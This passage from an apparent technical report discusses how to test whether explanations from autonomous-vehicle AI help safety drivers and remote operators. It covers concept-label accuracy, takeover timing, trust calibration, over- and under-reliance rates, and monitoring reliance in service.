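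The *Nature* version seems to come closer to the right measure, which is how well people can predict the vehicle's behaviour. MIT News reports that larger online studies used real road situations from Las Vegas, and that explanations significantly improved people's predictions. The article does not give the size of the improvement, which a safety case would need.

Participants in online studies also face no risk of injury. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that tested explanation errors in online driving simulations, warns that what people say they would do may not match what they do in real danger. If explanations improve people's predictions in an online study, that is a good reason to run a test with safety drivers, but it cannot replace that test.

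### Whether a concept means what its label says

CW-Net's developers call its explanations causally faithful because the path depends on the concept scores. The score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" can therefore influence the path, but this doesn't establish that the score measures whether a stopped vehicle is ahead.

Kenny and colleagues report a precision of 23% for the concept labels. Precision is the share of the labels the layer assigns that are correct, so most were wrong. Precision was 20% for "stopped vehicle", 10% for "close" and zero for "bike". These figures may make the layer look worse than it is, because precision tends to be low for rare concepts, just as most alarms for rare crashes are false. MIT News describes the concepts in the *Nature* version as accurate but gives no figure.

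Some errors may come from the planner. If it acts as though a vehicle were ahead, a report of a stopped vehicle describes the planner correctly even though no vehicle is there. The developers interpret the cone case this way. The score may instead respond to something else, such as the layout of that stretch of track. The layer has to copy the planner's decisions using a limited list of concepts, so training can reward it for encoding useful information under an unrelated label.

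Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it identify men. The model's performance does not suffer, so the problem is hard to detect, and it can occur even in concepts that the model predicts accurately.

A developer can check for this by correcting the concept scores by hand. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces a model's predicted concepts with the true ones. If the model relies on what the concepts mean, its decisions should improve, but the decisions of one of the models tested hardly improved. In the cone case, the developer would change the "stopped vehicle" score to its true value of zero, rerun the last stage on the recorded scene, and see whether the new path continues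 past the spot. If the vehicle still stops, something other than that score is enough to stop it.

How much a wrong label matters depends on what the driver has to predict. If the vehicle brakes whenever "approaching stopped vehicle" appears, the driver can learn to expect braking, whatever the score measures. But the driver may also conclude that the vehicle will brake for every real stopped vehicle, which does not follow. A prediction test should therefore include scenes in which the label does not match what is on the road.

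The zero for "bike" also affects the cyclist case. A layer that never correctly reports a bike will show nothing when a cyclist appears, even if the planner responds to cyclists and the information is carried under another label. The missing concept was a good reason to investigate, but only the later analysis of the planned path established the fault.

### From a correct belief to a timely takeover

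A driver can know exactly how a vehicle will fail and still take over too late. None of CW-Net's studies measured takeovers, so they cannot show whether the explanations would prevent a collision.

Takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and slower when they are busy with something else.

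For the 0.72 alarm, the safety driver has to start braking within 1.8 seconds on a dry road. An average takeover would come almost a second too late. A safety driver who is already watching the road should be faster than average, but has no time to work out what an unfamiliar concept means.

A takeover test should record steering, braking and how close the vehicle came to a collision, as well as how quickly the driver responded. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over. With five seconds, drivers reacted and decided faster but handled the takeover worse. The paper also cites a study in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control of the vehicle.

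Drivers who know what is happening can still be slow to take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in a simulator with three levels of traffic and three kinds of distracting task. Awareness of the situation sped up their first reactions, but the time they took to complete the takeover depended on their spare mental capacity. An explanation can make drivers more aware of the situation while using up that capacity.

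Safety drivers' takeovers are also hard to time because the drivers often act without any request from the vehicle, as the driver in the cyclist case might have done, so there is no request to time from. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) instead times the driver's first action relative to when the automation disengages, but this doesn't show whether the takeover came soon enough. In a simulator, the team controls when the danger begins and can measure from that moment. The team should report how many drivers were too late as well as the average, because a good average can hide a few very slow responses. In one experiment the paper cites, non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

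### Giving the explanation before the takeover

Wiehr and colleagues compared four ways of asking a driver to take over before a construction zone. The 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. A beep 15 seconds before the zone always signalled them to take over. The table shows what else they heard, how they ranked the four versions, and how they rated their time pressure on a 20-point scale.

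| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Median rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 4 | 6.57 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 3 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice | Warning of the coming request | Beep | 2 | 2.48 |
| Both | Warning and explanation | Beep | 1 | 5.35 |

Thirteen participants liked the combination best, but the study found no clear difference in ranking between it and advance notice alone. So most of the benefit seems to come from the notice. Eight participants complained that the combination took too long or gave too much information. When the explanation followed the beep, one participant understood the request to take over but forgot it while listening.

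The length of the message explains much of this. In one scenario, the explanation described another car's erratic driving in about 35 words. At 150 words a minute, that would take 14 seconds to say, almost all the time available before the construction zone. At the same rate, the half second available for the 0.72 alarm is enough for one word.

The study reports preferences, trust and workload, but not how well people took over. Wiehr and colleagues do, however, cite an experiment in which early explanations of the right manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision. A vehicle can give such an early warning only if it can predict the problem. It can predict a construction zone from its map, but, as they acknowledge, it can't predict 30 seconds ahead that somebody nearby will run a red light.

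### Longer messages and slower steering

People's preferences can also conflict with their performance. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested three versions of a spoken assistant with 39 people in a simulator. When they drove manually, the assistant warned them eight seconds before each hazard. One version described the situation ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), another predicted what would follow ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), and the third did both.

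| Message | Time to steer | Time to brake | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and prediction | 6.15 seconds | 5.18 seconds | 21 people |
| Situation only | 4.89 seconds | 4.93 seconds | 14 people |
| Prediction only | 4.67 seconds | 4.39 seconds | 4 people |

Drivers were slowest to steer when they heard the full message, the version people liked best. It takes five or six seconds to say, compared with two or three for the short ones, so drivers may have listened to the end before steering. Nobody crashed, and with eight seconds' warning, steering later may have been safe.

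The steering result is also less certain than it looks, because steering was one of 14 measures of driving. From the statistics Wang reports, chance alone would produce a difference this large in a single measure about 1.7% of the time. If the 14 measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in five. The differences in braking could easily be due to chance.

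Takeover times were almost identical across the three versions, at 7.35 to 7.44 seconds. The versions differed only during manual driving, so these times do not rule out an effect of explanations on takeovers.

A display also makes the driver look away from the road. At 44 mph, the speed of the Uber vehicle in Tempe, a car travels 39 metres during a two-second glance. Speech avoids this problem unless it comes with something to look at. In an earlier simulator study with 24 people, Wang found that robot-shaped assistants visually distracted drivers, while a conversational style was popular and led to better driving.

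### What to show, and when

Constant explanation seems to be a mistake. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises several studies of when a vehicle should explain its actions. In one, continuous explanations overloaded drivers and distracted them from their main task. In another, drivers preferred to hear the explanation just before the vehicle acted rather than afterwards. People also wanted explanations most in risky situations and near-crashes, when they have the least time to take them in.

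Studies agree less about what explanations should contain. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research in which explaining why a vehicle acts improved understanding and trust more than describing the action. But in *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues found that reasons are not always necessary. They drove passengers on real roads and used mixed reality to show what the vehicle perceived, what it was attending to, or both. Even with no reasons given, showing what the vehicle perceived improved passengers' sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort.

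A passenger may be reassured to see that the vehicle has detected a cyclist, but a safety driver needs to know whether the planner will respond, and in the CW-Net case it would not have. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) is more relevant to supervisors. It studied explanations designed to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, and found that they helped drivers orient themselves in unexpected events and judge the vehicle's behaviour accurately.

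Kim and colleagues also suggest using the estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation. The invented predictor could, for example, show its box when its output reaches 0.30, before the alarm sounds at 0.50. The driver would gain some time but would also see many more boxes when no danger followed.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, would decide whether to explain based on what the driver has seen. If a vehicle slows for a pedestrian whom the driver is already watching, an explanation is redundant and adds mental load, but it could be vital if the driver has missed the pedestrian. An eye tracker could help distinguish these cases. The driver in the cyclist case, however, presumably saw the cyclist but lacked knowledge of the planner. Rakotonirainy and colleagues treat such a gap between the vehicle's behaviour and the driver's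 expectations as a separate reason to explain. The first round of a prediction test can detect this gap, but an eye tracker can't because it only records where the driver looks.

McDermid and colleagues doubted in 2021 whether drivers could use explanations at the moment of decision. This was a practical judgement, not an experimental finding, and elsewhere in the same paper they expect explanations to help drivers understand a request to take over. CW-Net is evidence against a general version of the doubt, since a safety driver did use live explanations. But the vehicle repeatedly stopped near the cone, so the driver could use what they learned on one approach during the next. In the cyclist case, too, the change was in the driver's general level of caution.

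The doubt still looks right for an alarm that leaves only two seconds to respond, which favours teaching the safety driver about glare beforehand and showing only a box during the alarm. A team can test this by giving one group of drivers the training and the box, a second group only the box, and a third group a neutral message, then measuring the drivers' predictions and braking.

### Remote operators

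Remote operators usually have a different problem, because the vehicle has often stopped before they get involved. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote assistance as guiding, but not driving, a vehicle that has put itself into a minimal-risk state. One company has 70 operators on duty at any time. A stop can still be urgent because the vehicle may block an ambulance, and emergency crews had to step in during some of the incidents in the paper.

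The operator may know nothing about the scene beforehand. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts describe how an operator receives and confirms a notification, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation before sending instructions. An explanation that arrives with the notification could shorten the assessment, but it could also focus the operator's attention on the wrong thing, so a test should measure both time saved and wrong instructions.

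*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) offers a useful design for such a test. Novices and experts supervised a simulated robot that sometimes got stuck, and could intervene once per mission. The researchers recorded the robot's actions in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They logged when each person stepped in and where they sent the robot, then simulated what would have happened next. A team could adapt this design by showing half the operators an explanation and the rest a neutral message.

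The operators would also have to predict how the vehicle will respond to their advice. Suppose the vehicle from the cone case stops and sends a request for help. An operator who thinks the cone caused the stop may tell the vehicle that the cone is safe to pass, but it will stay stopped if the planner is waiting for a nonexistent vehicle to move.

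## Operational trust: testing whether people rely on the system when they should

A safety driver who can predict how the vehicle behaves may still accept its mistakes or overrule it when it is right. To test for this, a team has to separately measure how much the driver trusts the system, how much the driver relies on it, and how reliable the system is.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, in which a person expects a system to help them reach their goals although they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Both too much and too little reliance have caused harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24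 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They judge how appropriate trust is in three ways, illustrated here with the invented crash predictor:

- Calibration is how well the level of trust matches what the system can do.
- Resolution is how far trust changes when the system's capability changes. A driver who trusts a predictor that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution.
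- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. A driver with high specificity trusts the predictor less when the sun is low. The driver in CW-Net's cyclist case lacked specificity, having credited the planner with stops that a separate emergency system made.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) presents explanations as a way to build trust, but also warns that people who trust a vehicle too much may use it beyond its limits.

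### Warranted trust

People can trust a system the right amount for the wrong reason. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give a polished interface as an example of a different cause. A well-funded project may have both a good model and a good interface, but a user who trusts the system because of its interface will go on trusting it if the model gets worse.

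One proposed test is to measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. For the crash predictor, one group of safety drivers could use the normal version in a simulator while another used a version that misses more crashes in low sun. Both groups would see the same display. If the groups still trusted the predictor equally after a few hundred scenes, their trust would be largely unwarranted.

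Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its track record. Trust based on reasoning requires the user to understand how the system reached its output and to have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. An unfaithful explanation can't provide that understanding, and it may look equally convincing for a good predictor and a bad one.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust exists only where the user has something to lose. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

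### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A team can measure over-reliance as the share of incorrect outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of correct outputs that they reject.

Suppose people see 200 yes-or-no outputs from the crash predictor, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. The results below are invented.

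| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 120 of 160 | 150 of 160 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 6% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 140 of 200 (70%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |
| Agreement with the predictor | 70% | 91% |

The 158 correct decisions consist of 150 right outputs accepted and 8 wrong ones rejected, since rejecting a wrong yes-or-no output gives the correct answer. Someone who accepted every output without checking it would score 80%, slightly more than people with explanations, but a team that looked only at correct decisions would conclude that the explanations work.

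With explanations, people were also worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accepted 75% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points, which shrank to 14 points with explanations. They made more correct decisions with explanations only because they agreed more often with a predictor that was usually right.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Suppose all 40 wrong outputs are missed crashes, and every right output that people reject is a correct "no danger". Accepting a wrong output then means failing to brake for a crash, while rejecting a right one means braking needlessly. In the opposite case, all 40 wrong outputs are false alarms, and the right outputs that people reject are genuine alarms. In the table, needless braking has a harm score of 1 and a missed crash has a score of 100.

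| | Missed crashes | Needless braking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor misses crashes, no explanations | 20 | 40 | 2,040 |
| Predictor misses crashes, explanations | 32 | 10 | 3,210 |
| Predictor raises false alarms, no explanations | 40 | 20 | 4,020 |
| Predictor raises false alarms, explanations | 10 | 32 | 1,032 |

In the first case, explanations increase the harm from errors by more than half, and they make the outcome worse overall whenever a missed crash is more than 2.5 times as bad as needless braking. In the second case, they reduce the harm by about three-quarters. The reliance rates are the same in both cases, so a team can't use them to judge an explanation without knowing which kind of error they reflect.

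### Experiments on joint decisions

Many early experiments found that explanations helped people make better decisions, but most of them used a model far more accurate than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses one in which people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people helped by the model 75%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with this model would have improved their score.

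Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Every assisted group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, but copying the model on the review tasks would not earn them the largest bonuses.

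On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words supporting the recommendation scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved people's decisions when the model was right but worsened them when it was wrong.

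These results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, but the relative performance of people and the AI did. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54).

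*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and reading. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains. A gain over people alone can also come from accepting more of a good system's outputs, as in the 200-output example. Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, so results from crowdworkers may not apply to trained safety drivers.

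Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 non-professionals with experience of buying or assessing used cars to say whether cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants saw explanations. Half also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

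| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate conclusions | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but did not detectably change how often people rejected wrong advice. The separate conclusions made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Their effect appeared only when the two conclusions agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The group with the most information made correct decisions 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

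*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a safety driver's job. In a simulator, 48 experienced drivers each faced six "silent failures", in which the automation did not respond to a hazard and gave no warning. One group had no extra display. The others saw the vehicle's planned path, boxes around the objects it had detected, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the planned path ran into it, or both.

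Showing drivers the planned path raised their trust ratings by 15.5 points, and showing the path and boxes together raised them by 20.8. The average rating across the study was 45.7. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. The vehicle failed in the same six situations whatever the display, so its reliability cannot explain the difference in trust. The extra trust may still have been partly reasonable, because a driver who can see the planned path may notice when it is wrong.

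Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link. Drivers with displays reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported better awareness took over successfully more often. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew how it had ended, and a driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could also have missed a useful effect. Drivers took over in time in 186 of 218 failures. They would probably do worse on the road, because in the study they had practised one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive.

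None of these experiments measured how often trained safety drivers accept right and wrong alarms. A team still has to measure this before it can claim that its explanation improves reliance.

### When explanations help

An explanation is most likely to improve reliance when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which reliance depended more on whether people could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation.

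Suppose a vehicle stops and asks a remote operator for help, with the message "lane blocked by a fallen branch" and a box around the branch. The operator can check this against the camera image in two seconds, while assessing the whole scene might take thirty. If the box surrounds a shadow, the mistake is obvious. The operator can't check a message like "lane geometry contributed 0.31" against the image, so they would have to assess the whole scene anyway or trust the output.

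Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews are consistent with this. Most people could spot the model's mistakes unaided, and highlighting the words behind its recommendation improved their decisions by 5% when it was wrong. In the other two tasks, the mistakes were harder to spot, and the same kind of explanation made people more likely to follow the model's wrong recommendations.

An explanation that is easy to check may still cover only part of what can go wrong. In the branch example, the operator can confirm that the branch is there but not whether the vehicle has missed a cyclist behind it. Highlights have a similar drawback. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that starts positive and ends negative, where a reader who sees only the first sentence highlighted may stop there. When the model's confidence was low, they also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer.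 People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Asking people whether an explanation was useful is much easier than counting their mistakes, but the answers can be misleading. On the law-school questions, 63% of people who saw expert-written explanations that adapted to the model's confidence rated the model's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. For beer reviews, the figures were 70% and 57%, again without a significant gain in accuracy.

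Trust ratings also depend on features unrelated to a system's quality. Lee and See describe studies in which a formal photograph of the author made an article seem more trustworthy, and realistic images led people to rely more on a system that pointed out targets. In Wang and colleagues' study, the displays with a planned path got higher trust ratings, but the boxes alone improved drivers' reported awareness most.

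Satisfaction still matters in a safety case because drivers may ignore or switch off a display they dislike, and their complaints can reveal that it is too bright or too slow. A survey can supply the evidence of satisfaction that Ward and Habli's pattern requires, but it can't support a claim that drivers rely on the system when they should.

### Alternatives to explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides methods for reducing over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Explanations belong to the second group, but so do several simpler methods, and a test should compare an explanation with at least one of them.

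A confidence display is usually the easiest to add, and Bansal and colleagues found that it did about as well alone as with explanations. The scores have to be calibrated first, as Bansal and colleagues had to do with their model, so that outputs with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The problem is worse for the crash predictor, because on a road where fewer than two alarms in a hundred are genuine, a driver who read 0.72 as a 72% chance of a crash would be badly misled. A corrected display might show 2%, and drivers could learn to ignore it. Yet braking at 2% is worthwhile if it prevents the crash and a crash is more than about 50 times as bad as needless braking.

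Training on known failures suits supervisors who have too little time to read anything during an alarm, although it cannot cover undiscovered failures. Lee and See report that training in how reliability varies with the situation led to more appropriate trust in decision aids for air traffic controllers. Pilots who knew that a predictor of other aircraft's movements was imperfect divided their attention better between it and the raw data. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, because they can plan around it.

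A track record shows how often the system has been right, ideally in conditions like the present ones. For the invented vehicle, it might show that one alarm in 50 was genuine in ordinary light and one in 150 when the sun was low. It requires no access to the model's inner workings, so it cannot misrepresent them, though it can be out of date. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from real use as the most representative evidence of how a system behaves, as long as conditions do not change.

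One way to make people think for themselves is to ask for their decision before showing them the system's output. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods reduce over-reliance but demand more effort. They could work for a clinician or remote operator, but not for a driver who has half a second to react. Practice is more feasible for drivers. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people who took over a monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting its later failures.

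A fair test with safety drivers would therefore compare four groups: the tone alone, the tone with the box, the tone with training and a track record, and all of these together. If training and a track record reduce both kinds of error as much as the box does, the team can leave out the box and won't have to prove that it is faithful.

### Monitoring reliance in service

How much drivers rely on the system can change after it is approved. A driver who has had hundreds of false alarms may stop reacting to real ones, and months without trouble may make a driver less watchful. A team can monitor these changes in six steps.

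1. Log every output, what the driver did and when, the driving conditions, and the versions of the model and the display. The log must also cover times without an alarm, because doing nothing is how a driver accepts a missed crash.

2. Establish what was really happening. If the driver braked, nobody saw what would have happened otherwise, so the team has to rerun the scene in a simulator without the braking. Reviewers should judge danger from recordings that stop before the driver reacts, or the reaction will influence them. They should check all the overrides and a random sample of everything else.

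3. Sort the events, as Mishra and colleagues did, by whether the output was right and whether the person followed it. For a crash predictor, the table has to separate alarms from silence:

| | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, real danger | Right output accepted | Under-reliance |
| Alarm, no danger | Over-reliance | Wrong output rejected |
| No alarm, real danger | Wrong output rejected | Over-reliance |
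| No alarm, no danger | Under-reliance | Right output accepted |

4. Set limits before the data arrive, with a separate limit for each kind of error. The invented team might allow drivers to miss 5% of genuine alarms and brake hard at 10% of false ones. Any real danger that both the predictor and the driver missed would call for its own investigation. The team should also calculate the rates for low sun separately, because good results in ordinary light could hide a problem there.

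5. Add planted failures. Dangerous errors are rare, so the road supplies too few of them to estimate a rate. If drivers accept 6 of 10 missed dangers, the 95% confidence interval for over-reliance runs from 26% to 88%, which is almost useless. Regular simulator sessions with 40 planted misses would narrow it to about 30 percentage points. Drivers are probably more alert in a simulator, so the result is likely to be an optimistic estimate.

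6. Respond when a rate passes its limit. If drivers ignore genuine alarms, the most useful response may be to reduce the false ones. If they accept missed dangers, the team can retrain them, shorten their shifts or keep the vehicle off the road in the conditions concerned.

In the Tempe crash, the alert came too late for the safety driver to act on it, so her over-reliance would have shown up in a record of where she was looking but not in a record of her responses to alarms. The team should therefore log how long drivers look away from the road, as well as alarms and responses.

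Reliance needs to be retested after each model update, in addition to the checks on the explanations. Lee and See report that trust has inertia, and a system that starts out unreliable is still trusted less after it improves. If an update halves the false alarms in low sun, drivers who remember the old version may go on ignoring alarms there, which is now riskier because a larger share of those alarms are genuine. If an update makes the predictor worse in rain, drivers would rely on it too much there because of its past performance.

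The retest can follow Jacovi and colleagues' method, because the update has already changed the system's trustworthiness. The team measures how often drivers accept right and wrong outputs from the old version, tells them what has changed, and repeats the measurement with the new version. Reliance should rise in the conditions where the predictor improved and fall where it got worse. If reliance stays the same everywhere, the drivers need retraining before the new version goes on the road.
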